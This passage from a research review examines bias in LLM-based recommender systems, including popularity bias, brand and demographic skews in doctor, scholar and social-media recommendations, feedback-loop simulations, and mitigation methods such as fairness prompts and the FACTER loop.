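If a user has watched films with 1,000 and 4,000 ratings and is recommended films with 2,000 and 8,000, the score is log 2, or 0.69. The logarithms keep a few very popular films from dominating the average.

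The tests used MovieLens 10M, with five samples of 1,000 users. The language models were not fine-tuned and received only each user's viewing history. The hit rate measures how often the ten recommendations matched films held back from the user's record.

| Recommender | Popularity bias | Hit rate, ten films |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular films for everyone | 1.46 | 0.014 |
| Collaborative filtering by similar items | 0.96 | 0.282 |
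| Collaborative filtering by similar users | 0.63 | 0.411 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.067 |
| Claude 1 | 0.57 | 0.057 |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.081 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.38 | 0.054 |

Three of the four language models had less popularity bias than any conventional system in the table. They also found far fewer films that users liked, and bad guesses can lower the bias score. Random recommendations scored −4.02, because most films in the catalogue are obscure. Replacing about one film in twenty on the lists based on similar users with a random one would lower their score to GPT-4's. The low scores are good evidence that the models don't simply recommend blockbusters, but weaker evidence that they match each user's taste for obscure films.

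The two 2024 studies don't contradict each other. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned their model on interaction records, which are themselves skewed towards popular items, while Lichtenberg and colleagues used models as their developers released them. The two studies also compared the recommendations with different baselines.

Later work supports this division. Wang and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that off-the-shelf models often have weaker popularity bias than conventional systems, though language models can also amplify it. *EchoTrace* (2026) found that the effect depends on how the model is used. Two systems in which a language model only generated material for a conventional recommender increased popularity bias on all three data sets. A third, in which the model made the recommendations, left it unchanged or slightly reduced it, but 4% to 13% of the items it recommended did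 not exist. Invented titles can make a list look more varied without giving any real film more exposure. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) compared how often less popular items appeared among models' correct and incorrect answers and concluded that popularity bias persists. This comparison measures accuracy on less popular items, so it doesn't show that they get too little exposure.

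### Concentration on a few films, and newer ones

A recommender can also be unfair without favouring popular films, if it sends everyone the same few obscure ones. Deldjoo (2024), in *Understanding Biases in ChatGPT-based Recommender Systems*, measured this concentration for 610 MovieLens users. If $x_i$ is the number of times the system recommends film $i$, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index is

$$\mathrm{HHI} = \sum_{i}\left(\frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}\right)^2$$

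The inverse of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is easier to interpret because it gives the number of equally recommended films that would produce the same concentration. If a system recommends 50 films equally often and no others, the HHI is 1/50 and its inverse is 50.

| Recommender | 1/HHI | Median release year |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, simple request | 58 | 1999 |
| ChatGPT, asked to focus on the user's genres | 155 | 1997 |
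| ChatGPT, asked for lesser-known films | 29 | 2007 |
| ChatGPT, asked for unexpected films | 17 | 2006 |
| Item-based collaborative filtering | 348 | 1995 |
| LightGCN, a conventional network model | 95 | 1995 |
| Most popular films for everyone | 50 | 1995 |

When asked to recommend surprising films to 610 people, ChatGPT concentrated its answers as heavily as if it had only 17 films to choose from. It apparently draws on a standard set of films for such requests. The study's software dropped titles that it couldn't match to the catalogue, so the real answers may have been somewhat more varied.

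Deldjoo concludes that ChatGPT generally recommends items less fairly than conventional systems do, but the comparison used lists of different lengths. The scores for recommending the most popular films are exactly what a system would get by recommending the same 50 films to everyone, whereas the prompts asked ChatGPT for ten. Longer lists cover more of the catalogue, which makes the conventional systems look fairer. Even so, ChatGPT's genre-focused lists were less concentrated than LightGCN's.

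The difference in film age is harder to attribute to list length. Conventional systems rely on past ratings, and older films have more of them. ChatGPT has no data on how many people on the service have watched a film, and Deldjoo suggests that it treats a recent release date as a sign of novelty. If so, a request for variety may help makers of newer films more than makers of overlooked ones.

### Countries and brands

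*Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models* (2025) asked ChatGPT and Mixtral for "Top 100" lists of performers and recorded the performers' countries. The lists centred on the United States and other Western countries and included few performers from Asia or Africa. Asking in Spanish or Chinese shifted the lists only slightly towards countries where people speak those languages. The study had no listening data for comparison, so it can't separate a bias in the models from one in the music market. Similarly, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024), in *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, found that models associated positive attributes more with global brands than with local ones.

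Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, measured how strongly models prefer well-known brands. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and descriptions, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented ones. The models picked the known brand in all 670 valid trials. But in head-to-head tests, a rating advantage of about 0.075 stars was enough for the invented brand to win half the time. Claude was much harder to sway than the other two models. With the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won 22% of the time with Claude and 92% with GPT.

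Across all conditions, brand accounted for 1.2% of the variation in rankings, while ratings, prices and reviews accounted for 82.4%. These shares depend on the range of products tested, and would be different in a market where every moisturiser has 4.6 stars. New brands also start with few reviews, so a model that gives weight to review counts still favours established firms, even if it ignores brand names.

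Sellers can exploit this sensitivity. When one invented brand added a claim of clinical evidence to its description, the known brand's share fell from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine invented brands did so, the known brand's share recovered to 93.8%, because the claim no longer set any one brand apart.

### Which doctor the model recommends

Studies of provider demographics are less common because, as Ma and colleagues point out, platforms rarely record providers' protected attributes. Social media authors are one exception. Researchers can also invent the providers, as *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026) does.

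Researchers showed each of seven models, GPT-4o mini and six small open ones such as Llama 3.1 8B, five cards describing family doctors and asked it to recommend one. To isolate the effect of the doctor's name, they randomly and independently chose each doctor's rating, fee, number of reviews and other details, along with a name suggesting a gender and one of five ethnic groups. The models gave 40,068 usable answers. A model choosing at random would pick each card 20% of the time.

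| Change to the card | Effect on the chance of recommendation |
|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 points |
| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 points |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 points |
| Fifth on the list instead of first | −6.2 points |
| South Asian name instead of white | +2.9 points |
| Hispanic name instead of white | +2.8 points |
| Female name instead of male | +2.5 points |
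| Black name instead of white | +1.3 points |
| East Asian name instead of white | +0.3 points (could be chance) |

To compare attributes, the researchers divided each one's largest effect by the sum of the largest effects of all attributes. Ratings accounted for 37.7% of the total and fees for 24.1%, while ethnicity accounted for 3.5% and gender for 3.0%. As in the brand study, these weights depend on the ranges of values tested. If the lowest rating had been 4.3, the rating effect would have shrunk from 31 points to 23.

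The name effects are small beside those of ratings, but they accumulate over many patients. Women held half the cards and, on these figures, got about 53% of the recommendations, a group unfairness of 3 points. The gender and ethnicity advantages are roughly additive, so Hispanic women gained 5.7 points over white men and South Asian women gained 5.1. Gillani and Baig calculate that a female name helped a provider as much as a $12.50 cut in the fee.

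This reverses the usual finding in studies of human choice. The best-known of these, which the researchers cite, found that employers gave résumés with names like Emily or Greg 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with names like Lakisha or Jamal. That study was of employers, so it is an imperfect benchmark for patients choosing a doctor. The researchers suggest that developers overcorrected for bias in post-training, but they didn't test this.

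One of the study's own checks weakens the results for particular groups. Names intended to signal the same gender and ethnicity should have had the same effect, but their effects differed by far more than chance would explain. Some of the apparent preference for a group may therefore be a preference for a few familiar names.

The models almost never acknowledged any of this. Gender and ethnicity each appeared in at most 0.03% of the reasons they gave.

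Gillani and Baig also tested four newer Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5, on 50 of the card sets. All four chose women more often (22–24% of the time) than men (16–19%). They chose doctors with East Asian names 31–36% of the time, compared with 12–19% for white names and 9–13% for Black names. The models' agreement is limited evidence of a shared bias because all four saw the same 50 sets. If the East Asian doctors in those sets happened to have better ratings or lower fees, every model would have favoured them.

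### Which scholars come up

To judge whether models recommend real people too often or too rarely, researchers need a record of who could have been recommended. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Barolo, Valentin and colleagues, 2025) asked models to name physicists and found that they favoured senior and highly cited scholars. The models over-represented White scholars and under-represented Asian scholars. They also reproduced the predominance of men in physics, which counts as fair if the baseline is the profession's current makeup.

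In a sequel with the same title, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) checked 22 models against the American Physical Society's publication records. For Gemini models, searching the web made the names more accurate but the lists less diverse and less representative of the profession. This matters because current chat assistants often search before they answer.

*Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found a different pattern in the academic papers that three models recommended. The authors' gender, race and country didn't differ significantly from the real distribution, and white authors were slightly underrepresented. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the shares were equal. The task may also matter, since asking for experts encourages a model to name famous people, while asking for papers on a topic directs it to the content.

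### Where the user side meets the item side

A demographic cue in one user's prompt also changes the exposure of whoever made the items on the list. If $\pi_g$ is the share of users in group $g$ and $s_g(G)$ is the share of their lists that goes to items in group $G$, the total exposure of those items is

$$E(G) = \sum_{g}\pi_g\,s_g(G)$$

In the cold-start lists of Andre and colleagues, action films made up 35% of recommendations for the neutral prompt, 32% for "a male" and 18% for "a female". If a service with equal numbers of men and women put each user's gender into every prompt, the share of action films would fall from 35% to 25%. Makers of action films would lose more than a quarter of their recommendations to makers of other genres. With the 72% male audience of MovieLens 1M, the share would fall only to 28%, so the effect of the same stereotype on providers depends on the platform's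 gender mix.

If the cue instead moved men towards action films as far as it moved women away, and there were equal numbers of each, total exposure and GU would not change, but action directors would reach far fewer women. Adding up recommendations over all users hides this kind of segregation. A stereotype can even improve an item-side score, because two groups with different lists cover more of the catalogue than two groups with the same list. This may explain the results of a small test by Deldjoo with 80 MovieLens users, in which adding the user's gender to the prompt made recommendations less concentrated and raised the share of the catalogue that appeared from 2.6% to 2.8%.

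A bias towards popular items can also affect some users more than others. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (2021) tested seven conventional algorithms on listening records from Last.fm, and most of them intensified popularity bias for women. As a result, the recommendations match women's tastes less well, and the less famous musicians they listen to lose some of their audience.

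Who asks can also affect which people a model recommends. Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in the third audit called *Whose Name Comes Up?*, sent 928,800 requests for scholars to 43 models. The prompts gave the model a role, such as a doctoral student in Japan looking for an adviser. Of the features they varied, location most affected the diversity of the names. Prompts set in Japan produced accurate but homogeneous lists that favoured highly productive scholars, while prompts set in South Africa produced more names or details that didn't check out. Some personalisation by location is reasonable, since a student may want an adviser nearby. But South African scholars lose visibility if models recommend nonexistent people to local students.

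The doctor audit varied the patient's circumstances, such as having no insurance, but not the patient's gender or ethnicity, so it can't show whether the models' preference for women doctors is the same for all patients or stronger when the patient is a woman.

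## Whether the recommender widens gaps that already exist

Women on MovieLens choose relatively more romances than men, and older people on Twitter/X post more about the news. A recommender can reproduce such differences or exaggerate them. Researchers test which it does by comparing its lists with what people chose or wrote, with the lists of a conventional recommender, or with its own later lists once users have acted on the earlier ones. The three comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

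### Lists compared with past choices

Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas (2018), in *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems*, proposed a measure for the first comparison. For a group of users $G$ and a category of items $C$, the preference ratio $PR_S(G,C)$ is the share of the group's past selections that fall in the category. Dividing it by the category's share of the catalogue, $P(C)$, gives the group's bias. The same calculation on the recommendations gives a second bias, and the bias disparity is the relative change between the two:

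$$B_S(G,C) = \frac{PR_S(G,C)}{P(C)}, \qquad BD(G,C) = \frac{B_R(G,C)}{B_S(G,C)} - 1$$

Suppose romances make up 15% of a catalogue, 30% of women's clicks, and 60% of the recommendations women receive. The bias is 30/15 = 2 in the clicks and 60/15 = 4 in the recommendations, so the disparity is 4/2 − 1 = 1, which means the recommender has doubled the bias. A disparity of 0 means the recommender left the bias unchanged, and a negative disparity means it reduced the bias.

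The catalogue share cancels out, leaving $BD = PR_R/PR_S - 1$, so the result doesn't depend on how many romances the service carries. Because the measure is relative, it makes changes in small categories look large. A genre that makes up 1% of women's clicks and 3% of their lists has a disparity of 2, twice that of the romances, although it takes up only two more places in every hundred.

Tsintzou and colleagues applied the measure to 1,259 MovieLens users and a conventional recommender that finds similar users. Men's bias towards romance fell from 0.58 to 0.28. Women slightly preferred romance to begin with (1.03), but the recommender cut that to 0.85 and raised their bias towards action from 0.97 to 1.14. The data included 981 men and 278 women. When the researchers kept only 278 men, women's lists still shifted towards action, but by less.

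Action's share of the two genres rose from about 71% to 86% for men, and from 49% to 57% for women. Women's lists moved towards men's favourite genre, but the gap between the groups still grew from about 22 points to 29. Bias disparity is calculated for one group at a time, so the gap between them has to be calculated separately.

In simulated data with two equal groups that preferred opposite categories, the recommended lists were no more skewed than the data as long as each group made no more than 60% of its selections in its favourite category. Above that, the skew rose sharply, and the recommender ended up offering each group only its favourite. Users resemble people in both groups when their preferences are weak, but mostly people in their own group when their preferences are strong. *Bias Disparity in Collaborative Recommendation* (Mansoury and Burke, 2019) also reports that conventional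 algorithms can either amplify or reverse a bias in the data, so amplification is not unique to language models.

The closest evidence for current LLMs comes from Gan and Dong, who used a measure called SliceShift and found that stating a user's gender or age moved lists towards the group's typical items in all six tests. SliceShift compares a list made with the cue to one made without it, so it can't show whether the list is more typical of the group than the group's past choices are. Suppose women's past choices score +0.05 on the scale, the list without a cue scores −0.02 and the list with the cue scores +0.04. SliceShift is then +0.06, but the list is still less typical of women than their own choices are.

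*EchoTrace* provides a clearer case of overshooting, which happens before any recommendations are made. In one of the systems it tested, GPT-4o wrote profiles of 5,400 MovieLens users from their viewing history, including a guess at each user's gender. It labelled 85.9% of them men, although men make up 72% of the data set, and it was wrong about 25% of users. If these users had the same gender mix as the whole data set, the model must have labelled about seven in ten women as men. A recommender that relied on these profiles would treat most women as men.

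### Which authors a model picks from their posts alone

The most thorough test of amplification so far concerns social media. Earlier audits had to guess users' demographics from their profiles and posts. A ranking model may respond to the same clues, which makes it hard to separate the model's bias from the audit's guesses. In November 2026, Pagan and colleagues avoided this problem by using 10,000 Twitter/X posts by 1,000 people who had reported their gender, age, race, education, income, marital status, religiosity, ideology and party in a YouGov survey.

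GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each picked 10 posts from pools of 100 written at around the same time. The researchers used six instructions, from a plain "Rank these posts" to requests for popular, engaging, informative or controversial ones. They also used five levels of information:

1. the text alone
2. the text and the author's follower and activity counts
3. the text and the post's likes and retweets
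4. the text and both sets of platform data
5. all of this and the author's nine survey answers

Three models, six instructions and five levels make 90 conditions. Each condition used the same 100 pools of posts, so differences between conditions can't come from the posts available.

Given the text alone, the models were much more likely to choose posts about news and social issues. With the plain instruction, the share of such posts was 27.6 percentage points higher among the chosen posts than among the rest. The models also tended to choose longer, more negative and more opinionated posts and to pass over those that mentioned other users.

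These preferences help some authors more than others. News and social issues made up 15.3% of posts by authors aged 18 to 24 and 48.7% of posts by those aged 65 and over. The older group was 18% of the authors. If it also wrote 18% of the posts, it wrote about 25% of the news posts and 14% of the others. A model that preferred news this strongly and ignored everything else would then raise the group's share by

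$$0.276 \times (0.253 - 0.141) \approx 0.031$$

or about 3 points. The observed skew, averaged over models and instructions, was 3.5 points. The table shows this and other skews, which are a group's share of the chosen posts minus its share of the rest. The last column converts each skew into the change in the group's number of recommendations compared with random choice, again assuming that each group's share of posts matches its share of authors.

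| Authors | Share of authors | Skew, text alone | Change in recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over | 18.0% | +3.5 points | +18% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 15.7% | −2.7 points | −15% |
| Left | 20.4% | +3.8 points | +17% |
| Centre | 31.3% | −4.9 points | −14% |
| Right | 10.4% | +2.6 points | +23% |
| Black | 8.6% | −1.6 to −2.7 points, depending on the model | −17% to −28% |

These effects are very small by the study's main measure of effect size, $R^2$, which is the share of the variation in the models' choice of posts that a feature accounts for. It was 0.044 for topic and 0.029 for length, but only 0.004 for ideology, the strongest demographic attribute, and below 0.001 for religiosity and party. An author's demographics are therefore almost useless for predicting whether a model will pick a particular post. But a small group can't account for much of the overall variation, however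 badly it fares, and the figures in the table suggest that Black authors lost 17% to 28% of the recommendations that random choice would have given them. That loss matters more to those authors than the low $R^2$, but the estimate is less certain because it rests on only 86 people.

To see how much of the skew came from content, the researchers compared demographic effects before and after controlling for topic, length, tone and style. Of the 78 effects that were significant before the controls, 25 stopped being significant and three changed direction, and the typical effect shrank by about a third. The advantage for over-65s remained in all three models, while the disadvantage for Black authors remained only in Claude. The remaining effects could come from features of the writing that the researchers didn't measure, or from the models picking up on who wrote a post.

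A separate test gives little support to the second explanation. When the researchers asked the models to infer authors' demographics from a post, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini mostly refused. Claude got race right 79% of the time, but always answering "White" would have done as well, and it correctly identified only 17% of the Black authors. However, the probe experiments showed that a model's internal state can contain information that its answers do not.

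### What engagement data and stated demographics add

Likes, retweets and follower counts reflect earlier competition for attention. When the models could see likes and retweets, the $R^2$ for likes rose from 0.003 to 0.023, and the average author they chose had about 116,000 followers, up from 57,000 with the text alone. A few celebrities dominate these averages (the median author had 133 followers), but the models clearly used the like and retweet counts.

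Adding platform data generally widened the demographic skews, though racial skews changed little and the over-65s lost part of their advantage, perhaps because older authors' posts attract fewer likes. Then naming the authors' demographics as well made comparatively little further difference. With both added, the typical skew had widened from +4.0 points to +8.2 for left-leaning authors and from −5.0 to −9.1 for centrists. The disadvantage of authors whose education ended with high school had grown from −3.2 points to −5.7, and Republicans had gone from a small advantage to a disadvantage.

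The finding about stated demographics is limited. The researchers added the survey answers only after the platform data, so the experiment can't show how the answers would affect skew if added to the text alone. When the prompt asked for informative posts, the survey answers added slightly more skew than the platform data did. The answers also describe authors, and a model may treat a fact about the person asking quite differently. Still, the result implies that hiding authors' demographics would leave most of the skew in place.

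The instruction given to the models mattered more. The average skew across the nine attributes was 1.0 to 1.4 points when the models were told to pick popular, engaging or generally interesting posts, 2.6 points for informative posts and 3.1 for controversial ones. Men's share of the recommendations was about the same as their share of the other posts when the models picked popular posts, but 11.5 points higher when they picked controversial ones. The text accounted for 72% of the skew for controversial posts and platform data for 15%, compared with 29% and 58% for engaging posts.

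Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out personalisation, retrieval, browsing history and feedback, any of which could strengthen or weaken these patterns in a real feed. Their sample is older and more centrist than Twitter/X as a whole, and some groups are very small; only 17 authors are Asian. The three models date from 2024 and 2025. The study shows that these models widen gaps in a pool of posts, but it had no conventional recommender for comparison, so it doesn't show whether they widen them more than an ordinary engagement ranking would.

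An earlier audit by several of the same researchers supports the main pattern on more platforms. Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, gave GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash the text of posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit, with the same six instructions. The models chose 54,000 of the 540,000 posts they saw, though the paper counts all 540,000 as selections. On average, all three models preferred more polarised posts. This preference was second strongest with the plain instruction "Rank these posts", so leaving out an objective evidently doesn't make a model neutral.

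The earlier study's demographic results are weaker evidence, because two small language models inferred the post authors' characteristics and could not determine a political leaning for 37% of them. On Twitter/X, left-leaning authors' share of the recommendations was 9.0 points above their share of the pool, and right-leaning authors' share was 4.2 points below. The later study also found an advantage for left-leaning authors, but it found one for right-leaning authors too. The inferred labels may explain the difference, though the two studies also used different posts.

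### Compared with a conventional recommender

A platform choosing between an LLM and another recommender needs to know which would widen gaps more. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with DCN and GRU4Rec, two conventional ranking models trained on clicks. DCN combines features of the user and the item, and GRU4Rec processes a user's clicks in order. They used the same unfairness score as in their name experiments, described earlier, and calculated it here for the top five places.

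| Data and attribute | DCN | GRU4Rec | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, gender | 0.104 | 0.016 | 0.203 |
| News, race | 0.158 | 0.231 | 0.319 |
| News, continent | 0.324 | 0.158 | 0.711 |
| Jobs, gender | 0.080 | 0.137 | 0.220 |
| Jobs, race | 0.043 | 0.110 | 0.479 |
| Jobs, continent | 0.139 | 0.115 | 0.798 |

GPT-3.5 was the least fair model in every row, with unfairness 1.4 to 5.7 times that of the worse of the two conventional models. As with the scores for names, some of these figures are too high for a 0-to-1 scale, so only the ratios are informative.

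The comparison has a serious weakness because the news and job data contain no user demographics, so the researchers simulated them. They had trained a classifier to guess the group behind a name from the LLM's rankings, and they used it to assign each user a gender, race and continent based on past clicks. That classifier had done little better than chance on gender in GPT-3.5's job lists. The researchers then trained the conventional models with these labels as an input and measured the effect of swapping the labels.

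A label calculated from a user's clicks adds almost no information to the clicks themselves, so a ranking model is unlikely to rely on it much, and swapping it should have little effect. Real gender could carry additional information, and a conventional model trained on it might have become much less fair. The design therefore probably favours the conventional models, though by an unknown amount. The tests also differed, since GPT-3.5 was given a name and the other models were given a label. A conventional recommender with no demographic field would score exactly zero, however stereotyped its lists were.

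Comparisons of item-side bias don't consistently favour language models or conventional recommenders. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, for example, a fine-tuned language model favoured popular films more than a conventional recommender did in its first pick, but less over longer lists. Testing whether an LLM widens existing gaps requires comparing it with a conventional recommender on the same histories, using users' real demographics. No published study appears to have done this with a current LLM.

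### Repeated rounds of use

Recommendations influence what people choose, and those choices become the data for the next recommendations. Whether this feedback loop widens a gap depends on whether the lists are more skewed than the data. Suppose a user has made 50 selections, 70% of them action films, and in each round accepts seven recommendations, 90% of them action films. The record after $t$ rounds contains this share of action films:

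$$x_t = \frac{50 \times 0.7 + 7t \times 0.9}{50 + 7t}$$

After five rounds, the share of action films is 78%. If half of the new selections came from outside the recommender's lists and were still 70% action films, the share would be 74%. If the lists were only 60% action films, the share would fall.

Tsintzou and colleagues simulated five rounds with their conventional recommender, with users accepting about seven of ten recommendations. Preferences weaker than 60% faded, a preference of 60% stayed about the same, and stronger ones grew. A recommender can therefore reduce mild group differences and turn strong ones into polarisation.

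Xu and colleagues ran the first simulation with an LLM and demographic groups. In each round, the model ranked news for a user with a man's or a woman's name, and the simulated user picked the top item, which became part of the user's history for the next round. The researchers report that the model gradually recommended more art and education news to men than to women, which they describe as information bubbles.

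The evidence for this is thin. In the researchers' single-round test, women's names led to more art news, so if both results are right, the original gap reversed instead of growing. The simulation also has no control pairs of runs with the same name. Each top pick feeds the next ranking, so such pairs could drift apart too, and without them we can't tell how much of the drift comes from gender. The researchers also did not retrain the model on the new choices.

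*EchoTrace* simulated five periods of recommendations. In each one, the software added the system's recommendations to users' records as though they had accepted all of them, then retrained the system. The share of MovieLens users whom the generated profiles described as men rose from 85.9% to 86.8%. On Amazon book data, where the profiles described most users as women, the share of men fell from 12.4% to 11.9%. Both changes exaggerate the existing imbalance, but each is less than one percentage point and far smaller than the distortion GPT-4o introduced at the start.

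In the same simulation, users of a recommender built on OPT-6.7B, an older open model, had split into two clusters by the last period, and the distance between the clusters' internal representations had grown from 3.73 to 9.29. LightGCN, a conventional recommender, showed much weaker separation or none in the same test. But an algorithm grouped the users without using their demographics, and members of the two clusters had nearly identical tastes in genre. The growing distance is therefore not evidence that women and men were getting increasingly different films.

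The LLM also came to depend on its own output. For 86% to 92% of users, the item in the history that received most of the model's attention was one the system had recommended. When half of the new items were films the users had actually chosen, this share fell to between 45% and 65%, and the recommendations became more accurate over time instead of less. The bias was generally weaker in this version but persisted. Real users ignore many recommendations, so the version in which they accept everything is a worst case.

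A longer simulation suggests the opposite. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether users see an ever narrower range of products. They used Qwen3-8B to simulate about 5,000 buyers of office products and 19,000 buyers of toys over 15 rounds. In each round, every buyer chose one of five recommended items, and the researchers then retrained the recommender. They compared two conventional systems, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones that write an item's code token by token. Of the generative systems, only OneRec is built on a large language model.

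The generative systems generally kept a wider range of product categories in each user's lists. For office products, two users' lists overlapped less on average after 15 rounds with OneRec (0.064) than with SASRec (0.223). Larger versions of OneRec also used a wider range of item codes.

For toys, however, OneRec finished with the highest overlap of the four systems, at 0.057 against 0.050 for SASRec. Recommendations from every system also became more concentrated on a few items. The Gini index for toys rose from 0.598 to 0.907 with SASRec but only from 0.903 to 0.916 with OneRec, partly because OneRec's recommendations were already highly concentrated. Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did not check the simulated buyers against real ones, so small differences between systems mean little.

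A user's list can also narrow without becoming more like other users' lists. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that repeated rounds with conventional recommenders broadened what individuals bought but concentrated overall demand on fewer items. Most sellers can therefore lose exposure even when each user buys a wider variety of items.

None of these simulations with retraining tracked whether the lists recommended to women and men, or to any other real demographic groups, grew more different. Doing so would directly test whether an LLM recommender widens existing gaps over time, and MovieLens has the data for it because it records users' gender and age. According to *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), researchers evaluate most methods for reducing bias on a single round of data, and simulations have shown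 that some methods that work at first fail after repeated retraining.

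## Methods for reducing the bias and what they cost

Developers can change the prompt, retrain the model, edit its internal state or reorder the finished list of recommendations. Their options depend on their access to the model, and few published methods have been tested by anyone other than their inventors.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

The simplest remedy is to leave demographic facts out of the prompt. If a platform copies "gender is female" from a profile into each request, its engineers can remove the line so that it no longer affects the recommendations. Gan and Dong measure drift from the list a user gets without the cue, so by their definition, removing a stated attribute eliminates its whole effect. Removal probably does little harm to accuracy, since accuracy fell in 7 of 12 comparisons when Rampisela and colleagues added true attributes to prompts.

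Deleting demographic details from the prompt fails when something else in the prompt carries the same information. In tests by Xu and colleagues, names caused two to four times as much unfairness as a stated gender or race. Users' histories also reveal gender. Hua and colleagues never told P5 anyone's gender, yet a classifier recovered it from the model's hidden states with an AUC of 0.75. A platform can remove names from its prompts but not the history, because it needs the history to make recommendations.

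Recommendations made without a demographic cue also suit some people better than others. In the cold-start tests, Gemma's neutral film list had about as many action films as its list for a man, so deleting "female" gives a new female user something close to the male list. This satisfies counterfactual fairness but may still serve women worse. A platform that keeps no demographic records can't check whether it does.

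### Telling the model to be fair

Rotar and colleagues tested three instructions that anyone could add to a prompt. The first tells the model that it is an unbiased recommender that does not discriminate by gender, age or other sensitive attributes. The second asks it to reflect on potential biases and make its recommendations fair to every group. The third names the attribute, for example by asking for recommendations that are not biased with regard to gender. They tested the instructions on 300 job seekers and 300 news readers, using the same pronoun and role cues as in their main test.

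The table gives SNSR by list overlap for jobs, where 0 means that every group's list is equally close to the neutral one.

| Cue and model | No instruction | Unbiased role | Reflect on bias | Name the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Gemma 2 9B | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| Gender, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
| Gender, Mistral 7B | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |
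| Age, Gemma 2 9B | 0.571 | 0.366 | 0.467 | 0.360 |
| Age, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.504 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| Age, Mistral 7B | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.286 | 0.293 |

The instructions narrowed the age gaps, which were large, in eight of nine cases, but widened the gender gaps, which were small to begin with, in seven of nine. The most notable result was in the age test, where SNSV, the standard deviation across groups, fell 74%, from 0.208 to 0.054, when Llama had to reflect on bias.

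That figure needs qualifying because SNSV also falls when every group's list moves equally far from the neutral list, and because the instruction that produced the record was not the one that kept the age lists closest to neutral. The instruction also reduced Llama's accuracy, which Rotar and colleagues measured by how similar the recommended titles were to jobs the person later applied for. Averaged over the four age roles, Llama scored 0.413 without an instruction. According to the column headings in their accuracy table, it scored 0.293 with the "reflect" instruction, a loss of 29%. But they describe the unbiased role as Llama's worst instruction, which fits the numbers only if the headings are in the wrong order. In that case, the "reflect" score was 0.368, a loss of 11%. Either way, the abstract's claim of "comparable effectiveness" is generous for this case. Gemma and Mistral lost much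 less accuracy.

Naming the attribute in the prompt had a side effect on news recommendations. The team counted male and female words in the recommended headlines. When the prompt contained "her" and an instruction not to be biased by gender, female words became far more common, and many more headlines were about women's achievements and women's sport. The lists for "him" and "them" hardly changed. Telling the model to ignore gender evidently also prompts it to take gender into account.

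### Correcting the prompt after each violation

*FACTER* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2025) proposes a loop that, unlike a fixed instruction, responds to what the model recommends. The loop needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

1. Run the recommender on users whose later choices are known, and give each recommendation $\hat{y}$ a score. With $y$ as the item the user really chose and $\hat{y}_j$ as the recommendations to users with similar histories but different demographics, all converted into vectors, the score is

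$$S = \big(1 - \cos(\hat{y}, y)\big) + \lambda \max_j \lVert \hat{y} - \hat{y}_j \rVert$$

2. Set a threshold $Q$ that 90% of these scores stay under. This borrows from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to say how unusual a new one is.
3. Once the system is live, treat any score above $Q$ as a violation, and add an example of it to the system prompt under the heading "Avoid".

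One method adds warnings to the prompt about biased patterns the model keeps repeating, such as recommending romances to women but something else to men with similar histories. Fayyazi and colleagues reported that this reduced fairness violations by up to 95.5% on MovieLens and Amazon reviews, with little loss of accuracy.

A violation does not necessarily indicate bias. The first half of the score measures error, so a recommendation can be a violation because it is wrong, even when there is no difference between groups. The threshold is relative, so about a tenth of the calibration recommendations would exceed it even in a perfectly fair system. Computing the score for a live request also requires knowing which item the user wants, which is what the recommender is meant to predict.

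The threshold also moves. Fayyazi and colleagues describe it as tightening after each violation, by the rule

$$Q_{\text{new}} = \gamma Q + (1-\gamma)\min(Q, S)$$

A violation means that the score $S$ is larger than the threshold $Q$, so the minimum of the two is $Q$ and FACTER's update rule leaves the threshold unchanged. Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing FACTER*, rebuilt the system with help from the released code and the original researchers. Their version uses $S$ instead of the minimum, so every violation raises the threshold. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, a threshold of 1.00 and a violation of 1.40, the new threshold is 1.02. After ten such violations it is 1.16, so a recommendation scoring 1.10, which was a violation at the start, now passes.

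Violations therefore fall partly because the standard drops. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues replicated the fall in violations on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, but when they held the threshold fixed, neither the fall nor an improvement in group fairness measures appeared consistently. When they had the models rank fixed pools of 40 items, a plain fairness instruction did about as well as the loop. Both teams reported results from a third pass over the same test users, when the prompt already contained warnings drawn from those users.

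The "Avoid" rules have a drawback that none of these scores measures. A rule against recommending romances to women also applies to a woman with many romances in her history, so the recommender treats her differently from a man with the same history.

### Training on the same request under different names

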